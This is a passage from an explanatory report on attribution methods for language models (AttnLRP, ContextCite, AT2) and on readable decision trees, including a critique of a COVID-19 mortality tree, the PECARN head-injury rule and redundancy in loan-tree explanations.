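Rᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ xᵢ Rⱼ / zⱼ

where W holds the weights and R is relevance. If a neuron has inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of 3 and -2, its output is 6 − 2 = 4. If its relevance is 8, the inputs receive 12 and -4, which again add up to 8. The negative share shows that the second input counted against the result, something that attention weights cannot express.

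Layer-wise relevance propagation dates from 2015, before the transformer, and its standard rules do not fit attention well. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes several attempts to adapt it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf published two methods in 2021. The first weighted the attention matrices by a combination of gradients and relevance scores, then multiplied the layers together, as attention rollout does. The second left out the relevance scores and used only attention times gradient, which improved faithfulness in layers that connect two inputs. Both methods discard negative contributions, so neither can show evidence against an answer. In 2022, Ali and colleagues returned to propagating relevance through the network, but stopped it at the softmax so that it passed back only through the value vectors.

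AttnLRP has a rule for each operation inside attention. A head multiplies attention weights by values and adds up the products. For each product, Achtibat and colleagues give half the relevance to the weight and half to the value. If Aⱼᵢ is the weight that token j gives to token i, Vᵢₚ is component p of the value vector and Oⱼₚ is the head's output, then

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ Aⱼᵢ Vᵢₚ Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ)

The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax to the scores x that produced them:

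R(xᵢ) = xᵢ (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ Σₖ R(Aₖ))

The three-token example from the start of this report shows what the rules do. Its scores were 2, 1 and 0, its values were 0.1, 2.0 and -1.0, and its output was 0.466. We set the output's relevance to 0.466 as well.

| Token | Attention weight | Relevance of value | Relevance of weight | Relevance of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.033 | 0.033 | -0.243 |
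| B | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.188 |
| C | 0.090 | -0.045 | -0.045 | 0 |

Token A has the largest attention weight, but its score has negative relevance. A higher score for A would take weight away from B, whose value accounts for nearly all of the output.

The last column also shows that the softmax step does not pass on all the relevance it receives. The relevance of the weights totals 0.23, but that of the scores totals about -0.06. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a bias term, because a softmax whose inputs are all zero still outputs an equal share for every token. Relevance is therefore conserved only if the bias is included. Most earlier variants enforced conservation strictly at this step, which could make the scores numerically unstable.

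Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness on LLaMA 2 by removing tokens from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves. They also tested Mixtral and Flan-T5 on questions from SQuAD v2, a data set that marks the correct answer in the text, and checked how often the top-ranked token fell inside that answer.

| Method | Film reviews, area | Wikipedia, area | Answer found, Mixtral | Answer found, Flan-T5 |
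|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | -0.01 | -0.07 | 3% | 3% |
| Attention rollout | -0.64 | -3.49 | 5% | 2% |
| Chefer and colleagues' second method | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| Ali and colleagues' propagation | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

Rollout's negative areas mean that removing its highest-ranked tokens did less damage than removing its lowest-ranked ones. On questions about a text, it located the answer in the text about as often as chance would. A company that already uses rollout to cite passages should replace it. The choice among the better methods is less clear. Chefer and colleagues' simpler method came close to AttnLRP at finding the answer, but it also highlighted more text outside the answer. On Mixtral, the overlap between everything it highlighted and the marked answer was 0.40, compared with 0.72 for AttnLRP. AtMan, which suppresses tokens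 inside the attention layers and reruns the model, reached 0.83.

The SQuAD figures measure plausibility, because they assume that the model used only the marked answer. For company filings, the assumption that the answer came from the input matters more, because relevance propagation divides the logit among the input tokens even when the fact came from the model's parameters. Achtibat and colleagues prompted a small model with "Ice bears live in the" and it continued with "Arctic", which was not in the prompt. They traced the prediction to a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. An analyst who sees only the relevance of the input tokens would not know that the model had relied on its parameters. Removing the highlighted passage would reveal this, because the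 model would still give the same answer.

AttnLRP needs about two forward passes (runs of the model) and one backward pass (the computation of gradients), regardless of the text's length. The open-source library LXT implements it for LLaMA and other models. AttnLRP's rules are not settled. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution the "missing ingredient" in relevance propagation for transformers, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where the results of propagation don't match the effect of removing a token.

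### Learning which heads to trust

Removing passages and rerunning the model directly measures their influence on the answer. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) does this separately for each answer. It removes about half of the passages at random, records the probability of the original answer, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the answer from which passages were present. Each passage's coefficient is its score. The fitting procedure favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients, since an answer usually depends on only a few passages.

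Suppose only one sentence contains the net-debt figure, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 with that sentence and 0.1 without it. Removing the sentence lowers the log-odds from 2.2 to -2.2, so its score is about 4.4. If two sentences contain the figure and the probability falls to 0.1 only when both are missing, removing one sentence at a time would give each a score of 0. Random removals sometimes take out both, so the linear fit gives each about 2.2. These scores are more useful to the analyst, although they wrongly imply that removing either sentence alone would lower the log-odds by 2.2.

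The expense is the 32 runs for each answer. Attribution with Attention (AT2), the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, pays most of the cost once. It gives every attention head a coefficient θ and scores passage i as

scoreᵢ = Σₕ θₕ aᵢₕ

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers. The quantity aᵢₕ is the attention that head h gives to the whole passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer. In the four-head example, equal coefficients favour the first token. A coefficient of 1 for the head that found the net-debt sentence and 0 for the other three would score the sentence at 0.90 and the first token at 0.05.

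To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ran the model on 32 random removals of each, for a total of 64,000 forward passes. They started with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging, and adjusted them until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of the answer. Scoring a new answer then required no removals and took less than half as long as one forward pass, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights.

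ContextCite uses 64,000 forward passes to explain 2,000 answers, so a system that answers a few hundred questions a year has no financial reason to prefer AT2. A service that answers thousands a day recovers the cost of fitting AT2's coefficients almost immediately, but it has to fit them again whenever it changes models.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the methods on news summaries and three question-answering data sets, using 400 examples from each and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They measured the top-5 drop and how well the scores ranked random removals by their effect. AT2 did about as well as ContextCite's method with many removals, and better than averaged attention or gradients, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients fitted on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those fitted on the task itself, so a company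 may not need training examples from its own filings.

The comparison favours AT2 somewhat, because AT2 learns to predict the effects of removals and both measures test those predictions. An experiment on HotpotQA provides more independent evidence because it measured whether the model's answers were right, although the coefficients came from HotpotQA's own training questions. Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, two of which contain the information needed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages that a method scored highest and asked the model again. Answers improved more with AT2 than with averaged attention or with ContextCite's method at 32 removals.

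AT2 still has the limits of the attention weights it uses. It adds up a separate score for each passage, so it misses interactions, such as a footnote that matters only together with the table it corrects. Attention also affects the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those the model does not choose. If the model gives similar probabilities to this year's $420 million and last year's $380 million, it probably attends to both figures, and a coefficient for each head cannot separate them. AttnLRP can in principle, because it starts from the logit of the token that the model wrote.

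A model that writes out intermediate reasoning may copy the figure from the filing into that reasoning, and may then attend only to the reasoning when it answers. Removing the passage from the filing but keeping the reasoning would then have little effect on the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2 on a model of this kind, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, and scored the sentences of its reasoning as possible sources. To get back to the filing, an engineer would have to trace the answer to a sentence in the reasoning and then trace that sentence to a passage.

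### Faithfulness tests that rewarded keeping more words

A company choosing among these methods depends on faithfulness tests, and one widely used kind, the "soft" test, has a serious flaw. Deleting words outright produces unnatural text, so soft tests use each word's score as a probability. In a sufficiency test, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the input, and the test measures how close the model's output remains to the original. Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with generally higher scores keeps more words and so looks better, regardless of how well it ranks them.

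On film reviews with Llama, random scores did better on sufficiency than every established method in the comparison. Random scores kept 80 words on average and had a sufficiency of 0.132. Attention weights kept 17 words and scored 0.052, and Integrated Gradients kept 18 and scored 0.089.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01 have an average of 0.36. Their square roots are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the average rises to 0.5 and the ranking is unchanged. Huang and Chan repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% and computed the area under the curve.

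With this correction, random scores fell to last place on sufficiency for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, averaged over five data sets. Except for ReAGent, which was slower and did worse, the other methods had averages within 0.02 of one another for each model. Last-layer attention was in the middle of this group, and on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B it had the highest sufficiency of any method. These results show that last-layer attention is not always worse than gradients, but they do not restore the credibility of Chen and colleagues' heatmaps.

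Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention with gradients, had the best average comprehensiveness on both smaller models. On one of them, last-layer attention would have the higher average if BoolQ were excluded. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions on which comprehensiveness was several times higher than on most of the other data sets. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses by its performance on each data set, an advantage that the other methods did not have.

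Huang and Chan's most important result for citing passages is that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. A citation is useful because it is short, and no method helped much at short lengths in their tests. They could not tell whether the models need more context or the methods ranked the wrong words highest. Their tasks were mostly sentiment, yes-or-no questions and open-ended writing, so the result may not apply to a filing where one sentence contains the answer.

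They did not test AttnLRP, AT2 or ContextCite, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues left AttnLRP out of their comparison. A company choosing among the three would have to run a removal test on its own documents.

### Memory, architecture and access

An engineer who wants attention weights may find that the software never stored them. Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention compute the weights as needed and do not keep the full matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. For a filing of 100,000 tokens, each head has 100,000 × 100,000 weights, so storing them all at two bytes each would take about 20 terabytes. Half of the weights are always zero because tokens cannot attend to later ones, but the remaining 10 terabytes would still fill the memory of 128 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each.

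Citing a passage requires only the attention weights from the answer's tokens. For a 50-token answer, that is 50 × 100,000 × 1,024 weights, or about 10 gigabytes. A program that handles one layer at a time needs only 320 megabytes. AT2 can recompute just these weights from vectors saved while the model was writing. Relevance propagation has to go back through every layer and position, and Achtibat and colleagues list special kernels for it as future work.

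Some newer architectures replace softmax attention in many layers with a running summary of fixed size, much as an LSTM does. Those layers have no attention weight for each earlier token, so AT2 could use only the remaining attention heads and would miss information that reached the answer through the other layers. Relevance propagation can continue through any operation that has a propagation rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies its rules to the individual operations that the software records during a run, so it does not need a separate version for each architecture. ContextCite is unaffected because it only removes text and reruns the model.

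Access is a stricter limit, because companies that host closed models generally do not give customers the attention weights or gradients. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their method works only on open models for this reason. The same applies to AT2 and AttnLRP. ContextCite needs only the probability of a fixed answer after each removal, but the host has to provide that too. A customer could give the same filing to an open model and read its attention instead, but the result would explain the open model's answer and could be wrong about the closed model's.

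A company could instead use an open-weight model to generate the answers. Edwards and Emberson, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), estimate that open models are about four months behind. Many companies could accept that lag when looking up figures in a filing, in return for a model whose citations they can test.

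## A three-test decision tree for COVID-19 mortality

A decision tree short enough to read in full can still make bad predictions. In May 2020, Yan, Zhang and colleagues published a tree this short in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*. It used three blood tests to predict whether a hospital patient would survive, at a time when doctors had to ration intensive-care beds. Within months, other hospitals were applying it to their own patients.

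### From many trees to four rules

Yan and colleagues began with the records of 375 patients at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, of whom 174 had died. They trained XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, and ranked the features by how much the ensemble relied on them. Three blood tests came out on top:

- lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks out of damaged cells
- C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation
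- lymphocytes as a percentage of white blood cells, which often fall in severe infections.

They then set the ensemble aside and trained a single tree on these tests, using the 351 patients who had all three results. Fidelity to the ensemble therefore doesn't matter here, because the small tree is itself the model that a hospital would use. It has four decision paths:

1. If LDH is 365 units per litre or more, predict death.
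2. If LDH is below 365 and CRP is below 41.2 mg per litre, predict survival.
3. If LDH is below 365, CRP is 41.2 or more and lymphocytes are above 14.7%, predict survival.
4. If LDH is below 365, CRP is 41.2 or more and lymphocytes are 14.7% or less, predict death.

A man might have an LDH of 340, a CRP of 80 and 12% lymphocytes. His LDH is below the first threshold, but his CRP is above the second and his lymphocytes are below the third, so rule 4 predicts that he will die. With 16% lymphocytes, he would fall under rule 3, which predicts survival.

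The team tested the tree on 110 later patients from the same hospital, 13 of whom died. All of its predictions of survival were right, as were 81% of its predictions of death. Those rates correspond to 16 predicted deaths, including all 13 actual deaths, and 107 correct predictions out of 110. The main claim was that, on earlier blood samples from the same patients, the tree was about 90% accurate an average of ten days before the outcome.

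Thirteen deaths are too few to support much confidence in the tree's detection rate. A tree that catches all 13 could have a true detection rate as low as 75%, based on the usual 95% confidence interval. The tree also depended on which patients were in the training set. When it was retrained on 1,000 random splits of the Wuhan data and tested on the same 110 patients, between 52% and 81% of its predictions of death were correct, so the published figure was at the top of the range.

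### What happened in other hospitals

Quanjel and colleagues applied the tree to 305 patients in the Netherlands, using blood taken at admission. Dupuis and colleagues applied it to patients entering intensive care in France. *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19* (Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues, 2022) later analysed both groups alongside 344 of the Wuhan patients and compared the tree with a model that used only the patient's age. The Indian figures in the table come from *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues, 2021), which used records from two hospitals in New Delhi.

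| Patients | Number | Deaths | Predicted to die | Of these, died | Deaths missed | AUC, tree | AUC, age alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 344 | 154 | 182 | 144 | 10 | 0.868 | 0.833 |
| Netherlands | 305 | 61 | 200 | 53 | 8 | 0.633 | 0.775 |
| French intensive care | 116 | 42 | 100 | 39 | 3 | 0.552 | 0.645 |
| India | 120 | 25 | 55 | 22 | 3 | – | – |

The prediction counts follow from the published rates and group sizes. Chatterjee and colleagues call the tree's two rates "sensitivity" and "specificity", but the rates fit the group sizes and the AUC only if they are the shares of predicted survivals and predicted deaths that were correct. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, with ties counting half, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

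In the Netherlands, the tree predicted death for almost two thirds of the patients, and about three quarters of those predicted to die survived. In French intensive care, it predicted death for 100 of 116 patients, which is little help to a doctor deciding whom to treat first. The tree missed few deaths in either country because it predicted death for most patients.

Age alone had a higher AUC than the tree in both European groups, although the difference in France could be due to chance. Part of the gap arises because AUC favours a model that ranks patients on a fine scale over one that only outputs yes or no. But even with a single age cut-off, the average of the detection rates for deaths and survivals was 0.750 in the Dutch data, compared with 0.633 for the tree.

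Barish and colleagues tested the tree on patients of Northwell Health, a large hospital group in New York. They judged it to be of limited clinical use, and objected that Yan and colleagues had trained it on samples from the end of the hospital stay, but doctors need a forecast at the start.

The tree seems to have detected how ill patients were when their blood was drawn, and then treated severe illness as a sign that they would die. The Indian results show this most clearly. Among patients who recovered, the tree predicted survival for 21 of the 23 with mild illness, 31 of the 42 with moderate illness, and only 10 of the 30 with severe illness.

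Makhija and colleagues had records for 841 Indian patients but could apply the tree to only 120 of them, because most had not had all three tests. The same team had to leave LDH, the test at the root of the Wuhan tree, out of its own models because only 305 patients had a result for it. Those models are described in *Severity and Mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* (Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues, 2021).

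### Death rates and the timing of the blood test

In the Wuhan training data, 46% of patients had died, a far higher share than most hospitals see. When deaths are rarer, even an equally sensitive rule produces more false alarms for each death it catches. The table lets us estimate this effect. Among the 344 Wuhan patients, the tree caught 93.5% of deaths and correctly predicted survival for 80% of survivors. If it had done equally well on 1,000 patients with the Dutch death rate of 20%, it would have caught 187 of 200 deaths and wrongly predicted death for 160 of 800 survivors. Its predictions of death would have been right 54% of the time, down from 79% in Wuhan. The actual Dutch figure was 26.5%, so the lower death rate accounts for only about half of the fall. In France, where 36% of patients died, it accounts for very little of the fall.

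The rest comes from survivors whose LDH was above the tree's threshold of 365. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, three quarters of the Wuhan survivors had an LDH of 312 or less. More than a quarter of the Dutch survivors and more than half of the French survivors were above 365, and the French median was 389. Patients in intensive care are seriously ill whether or not they later recover, so a threshold that separates patients who die from those who recover on an ordinary ward can't be expected to do so in intensive care.

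Timing probably made this worse. Yan and colleagues trained the tree on each patient's final blood sample. Just before death, organs are failing and LDH is often very high, while a patient about to go home has nearly normal blood. A tree can separate those two groups easily, but the task is harder at admission, when patients who will recover may be as ill as those who won't. The printed rules omit when the sample should be taken, so a reader can understand every threshold and still be wrong about which data the tree was fitted to. Makhija and colleagues, for example, described it as based on values from the day of admission.

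Prediction at admission can work, however. *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*, a study of patients in China and Germany, built separate trees for different points in the hospital stay. In the Wuhan patients, LDH alone at admission classified 87% of samples with more than 96% accuracy, but the other 13% required a combination of five features. The tree for samples at discharge was simpler, as one would expect if the outcome is easier to predict from blood taken late in the stay.

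Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, objected to the yes-or-no outcome. The Wuhan tree put a patient who died the next day in the same class as one who died three weeks later. Ferreira reanalysed the original data with methods that account for how long each patient survived, which is closer to what a doctor planning bed use wants to know.

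### One enzyme, two scales

LDH results depend on the laboratory as well as the patient. Laboratories measure how fast the enzyme works, not how much of it there is, and they can run the reaction from lactate to pyruvate or the reverse. *Investigative algorithms for disorders affecting plasma lactate dehydrogenase* adds that reagents vary and that results can differ greatly between manufacturers.

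The Indian hospitals used an LDH kit with a normal range of 240 to 480. Makhija and colleagues thought the Wuhan hospital had most likely used one with a range of 135 to 250. A result of 400 is normal on the Indian kit, but rule 1 predicts death at that value. Scaled by the ratio of the two upper limits, 250 to 480, the result becomes 208, well below the threshold. Makhija and colleagues converted their values before running the tree, so the difference in scale should not explain their poor results unless the conversion was inaccurate. They also suggested that genetic differences in LDH levels between populations might contribute, but did not test this.

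Reeve and Twomey had already raised the laboratory problem in a letter published in the same journal as the tree. Someone who copied the number 365 from the article without the name of the assay could have followed the rule exactly and got the wrong answer.

### 364, 366 and the case for a probability

A patient with an LDH of 364, a CRP of 30 and 20% lymphocytes falls under rule 2, so the tree predicts survival. If the LDH were 366, it would predict death. Repeating the blood test on the same sample could produce that two-unit difference. The tree also treats an LDH of 364 the same as one of 64.

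Zhou, Chen and Lei (2020), in *Do not forget interaction*, made this objection and proposed logistic regression on the same three tests instead. Logistic regression adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of death, then converts these to a probability. With L for LDH, C for CRP and Y for the lymphocyte percentage, their model is

log-odds = −4.976 + 0.0144L − 0.3053Y + 0.04378C + 0.0004766LY − 0.00006748LC

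The last two terms are interactions, which let the effect of LDH depend on the other tests. For the patient above, the model's predicted probability of death barely changes between an LDH of 364 (14.3%) and 366 (14.8%), but falls to about 0.02% with an LDH of 64.

Zhou and colleagues still needed a yes-or-no answer to compare their model with the tree, so they predicted death when the probability exceeded 0.8. This patient would reach that threshold at an LDH of about 509. The cut-off is as abrupt as the tree's, but a doctor who sees 79% for one patient and 81% for another knows that their predicted risks are close.

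The case for replacing the tree is weaker on accuracy. Logistic regression classified 108 of the 110 test patients correctly, one more than the tree. Zhou and colleagues reported 93.9% accuracy and an average lead time of 11.3 days over all blood samples, but these included samples from the patients used to build the model. They had also adjusted the 0.8 cut-off to perform well on the test data. LDH alone had an AUC of 0.957 in their cross-validation, and the full model raised this only to 0.972.

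A probability is easier to adapt to a new hospital. If only the death rate differs, a statistician can correct the constant in the formula. Adjusting from the training sample's 45% death rate to the Dutch 20% means subtracting about 1.2 from the constant, which lowers the patient's predicted risk from 14.3% to about 5%. This correction doesn't help if the relationship between the tests and death has also changed, or if the laboratory uses another LDH scale.

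A different kind of model may also fail to transfer to new patients. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* describes a model based on age, sex and the same three kinds of blood test. Its AUC was 0.91 in the patients used to build it and 0.88 at the earliest time point in a second group, but only 0.60 in a third.

### The reply, and what readability contributed

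Yan and colleagues replied to their critics in the same journal in 2021. Their reply to the letter on laboratory methods took one page. Their reply to the New York team was longer and reused the title of that team's letter, *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model*. Their original article had already acknowledged that they needed a larger and more representative group of patients. That caveat is a reasonable defence against the charge that they had presented the thresholds as universal, but it is less helpful to a doctor with the four rules on a card, because the card doesn't show which patients they apply to.

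The tree's simplicity did help its critics. A hospital needed only three results per patient to test it, and critics could trace its failures to particular parts, above all the LDH threshold. A laboratory specialist who had never trained a model could see that the threshold of 365 was meaningless unless the assay was specified. The mortality model that Bhatia and colleagues built for Indian patients combines 100 trees and 33 features. Another hospital would have needed far more data to test it and would have found it much harder to trace a poor result to its cause.

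But Yan and colleagues could read the tree too, and its rules looked medically sensible. High LDH, high CRP and few lymphocytes are all signs of severe disease, so the rules gave nobody a reason to doubt the tree before it was tested on other patients. The rules don't include the death rate in the training data, the day of the blood test or the laboratory method, and only data from elsewhere could show how much these mattered.

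### A rule for children's head injuries

The PECARN rule shows that a rule derived from a decision tree can stay accurate in new hospitals. PECARN, the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network, is a group of American emergency departments. Kuppermann and colleagues published its rule in 2009. The rule identifies children with an apparently minor head injury who are very unlikely to need a CT scan, so that they can avoid radiation that slightly raises their risk of cancer.

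Kuppermann and colleagues enrolled 42,412 children at 25 hospitals. Doctors recorded their findings on a standard form before they knew any scan results, so the data contained what doctors would know when they later used the rule. Of the children, 376 (0.9%) had a clinically important brain injury, meaning one that led to death, brain surgery, more than a day on a ventilator or at least two nights in hospital.

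The researchers used recursive partitioning, the repeated splitting that builds a decision tree, and set it to treat a missed injury as far worse than an unnecessary scan. They derived separate rules for children under two and for older children. An older child is at very low risk if all six of these statements are true:

- The child's mental state is normal.
- The child did not lose consciousness.
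- The child has not vomited.
- The accident was not severe, as a fall from a great height would be.
- There are no signs of a fracture at the base of the skull.
- The child does not have a severe headache.

The rule for younger children replaces vomiting and headache with signs a doctor can check in a baby, such as scalp swelling or a parent's report that the child is behaving oddly.

A child who meets all the conditions generally doesn't need a scan. An abnormal mental state or signs of a skull fracture put the risk above 4%, so the rule recommends a scan. The children in between have a risk of about 0.9%. A five-year-old who fell from a chair, vomited once and otherwise seems well belongs to this group. The doctor can watch her for a few hours or order a scan, depending on whether she gets worse, how experienced the doctor is and what the parents prefer. The Wuhan tree has no middle group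 and makes a prediction for every patient.

Kuppermann and colleagues validated the rules on 8,627 children whose data had not been used to derive them. The rules identified all 25 important injuries in the younger children and 61 of 63 in the older ones, and neither of the two missed children needed brain surgery. Detection rates are more informative than overall accuracy here, because important injuries are so rare that a rule declaring every child safe would be right more than 99% of the time.

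These validation patients came from the same network, much as Yan and colleagues' test patients came from the same hospital. Babl and colleagues provided stronger evidence in 2017 with a study of about 20,000 children in Australia and New Zealand. Among the children to whom the rules applied, the rules caught all 38 important injuries in those under two and 97 of 98 in the older group. This success does not show that trees are more reliable than other models, because PECARN had over a hundred times as many patients as the Wuhan tree, measurements from the right moment, and the narrower task of finding children who were safe to leave unscanned.

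Later analyses of the American data suggest that the rule could still be more precise. Lee and colleagues (2014) found an important injury in about 0.5% of children who had lost consciousness but had none of the rule's other warning signs. These children have a lower risk than the average for the middle group, so a doctor has more reason to observe them than to scan them. Bertsimas and colleagues (2019) applied a newer method that optimizes the whole tree instead of choosing one split at a time. Their trees identified more children as low-risk while missing about as few injuries, but the study used the same data set, so the improvement still has to be tested in other hospitals.

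Whether an accurate rule helps also depends on how well doctors do without it. In another analysis of the Australian and New Zealand data, Babl and colleagues found that doctors using their own judgment had planned scans for 158 of the 160 children with important injuries, though they scanned fewer than one in ten children overall. If those doctors scanned every child outside PECARN's lowest-risk group, they would order many more scans and find at most two more important injuries.

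## Redundant reasons on the path through a loan tree

Rule 2 of the five-leaf loan tree refuses the applicant with a low income, ten years in the same job and a missed repayment. If the lender gives her this rule as the explanation, her ten years in the job will be listed among the reasons for refusal. Yet long employment never counts against anyone in this tree. It appears in the rule only because the tree tests employment before arrears. Her income makes no difference either, since rule 4 refuses applicants with arrears and a high income, so her arrears alone are enough for refusal.

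The COVID-19 tree has the same flaw. Its fourth rule predicts death, and the first of the rule's three conditions is an LDH below 365. That condition is redundant, because the tree predicts death at any LDH level if the other two hold. A doctor could mistake an LDH below 365 for a sign of danger, although high LDH points to severe disease.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, describe a simple way to remove redundant conditions. The method starts with every feature on the path fixed at the applicant's value. It then frees one feature, so that it can take any value, and checks whether a leaf with a different outcome can now be reached. If not, it drops the feature permanently. Otherwise, it fixes the feature again. It repeats this check for each remaining feature in turn.

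| Feature freed | Still fixed | Leaves within reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Long employment, arrears | Rules 2 and 4 (both refuse) | Drop income |
| Employment | Arrears | Rules 1, 2 and 4 (all refuse) | Drop employment |
| Arrears | Nothing | All five, including two approvals | Keep arrears |

What remains is a sufficient reason, or abductive explanation. Let F be the set of all combinations of feature values, κ(x) the model's prediction for a combination x, and v the applicant's own values. A set S of features is sufficient if

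for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any feature. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so the program only has to try dropping features one at a time. With 20 features, that means 20 checks instead of about a million, one for each subset.

The applicant may be more interested in what would have got her the loan. A contrastive explanation is a set Y of features for which

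there is an x in F such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

and from which no feature can be dropped. For a tree, the program finds these sets by comparing the applicant with every leaf that has a different outcome. To reach rule 3, which approves, she would only need to have no arrears. To reach rule 5, she would also need a higher income, which is more than necessary. The smallest change that reverses the decision is therefore in her arrears. The definition ignores whether she can make the change. She can repay what she owes, but if the lender counts any missed repayment in her history, she cannot undo it.

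A second applicant, with a low income, a short time in her job and arrears, falls under rule 1, which tests only income and employment. Neither condition on her path is redundant, and together they are a sufficient reason to refuse her, but her arrears alone are another. She has two contrastive explanations, since to be approved she would have to clear her arrears and change either her income or her employment. If the lender showed her only the path, she might find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused under rule 4.

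Izza and colleagues mostly restrict their explanations to features on the path, so that one explanation covers everyone who reaches the same leaf. They acknowledge that a contrastive explanation restricted in this way may give only part of the change an individual needs. This is a serious limitation for a lender advising an applicant, but the lender can remedy it by running the procedure on all of the applicant's features.

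### Finding one reason and finding the shortest

For a single tree, each check is one walk through the tree that skips branches ruled out by the fixed features. Finding one sufficient reason takes polynomial time, at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. For a tree with 45 nodes and 20 features, that is at most about 900 node visits.

The result can depend on the order in which the program frees the features. For the second applicant, freeing income first leaves her arrears as the reason, while freeing arrears first leaves low income and short employment. Neither reason contains an unnecessary condition, but the first has one condition and the second has two.

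A program can guarantee the shortest reason by using the fact that every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. The second applicant's arrears appear in both of her contrastive explanations, while income appears in one and employment in the other. A shortest sufficient reason is a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each contrastive explanation. Listing the contrastive explanations is easy, because a tree has at most one for each leaf with a different outcome, but choosing the smallest set is hard. Izza and colleagues point to a proof that finding a shortest sufficient reason for a tree is NP-hard.

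Even the basic check is difficult for tree ensembles. In one tree with 20 leaves, a program can examine every leaf. In a forest of 100 such trees, an input reaches one leaf in each tree, giving 20¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹³⁰) combinations of leaves. Many are contradictory, because one leaf may require a high income and another a low one. The program has to find out whether any consistent combination produces enough votes to change the outcome, which it cannot do by examining each tree separately. More generally, *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) notes that explaining a classifier's decisions in this way is intractable unless P = NP.

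Researchers therefore translate the model into logical formulas and pass the question to a general-purpose solver. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) argues that the worst case often does not occur in practice, and cites decades of progress in such solvers. But in an earlier paper, *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), he calls scaling to complex models the approach's best-known limitation. A lender with a large forest would have to time the solver on its own model.

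### Redundancy without limit

Better training cannot always remove redundant conditions. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of m warning signs, such as arrears, a bankruptcy or an unpaid tax bill. A tree that tests one feature at a time has to check the signs in some order until it finds one or runs out. If an applicant has only the last sign on the list, her path contains m tests, and all but the last record signs she doesn't have, even though the last sign alone is enough for refusal.

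Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that computes this rule exactly has such a path, whatever order it tests the signs in, if it makes no pointless tests. With 20 warning signs, 19 of the 20 conditions on that path are redundant, and with 100 signs, 99 are. So the path can be any number of times longer than the sufficient reason, even in the smallest possible tree. How many applicants this affects depends on the data. If the tree tests the most common signs first, few refused applicants will have long paths.

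Redundancy arises because a tree's paths cannot overlap, while sufficient reasons often do. The loan tree's policy is to refuse anyone with arrears, and anyone with both a low income and a short time in the job. Some applicants meet both descriptions, but a tree must send each of them to a single leaf, so it needs extra conditions to keep the groups apart. No tree can implement this policy without a redundant condition. Izza and colleagues argue that trees with no redundant conditions on any path will be very rare in practice.

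### How much redundancy trained trees contain

To measure redundancy in practice, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public data sets with between 2 and 58 features. They used Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce readable trees, with a maximum depth of six, and ITI, an older tool, with pruning. On average, 32% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 47% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one redundant feature.

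They also examined published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two programs that search for the tree that best balances few errors against few leaves. The table gives results for some of the Interpretable AI trees and these optimal sparse trees.

| Data | Tool | Paths | Paths with redundancy | Redundant features on those paths, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Interpretable AI | 23 | 73% | 25% |
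| German credit | Interpretable AI | 13 | 38% | 29% |
| Handwritten digits | Interpretable AI | 61 | 0% | – |
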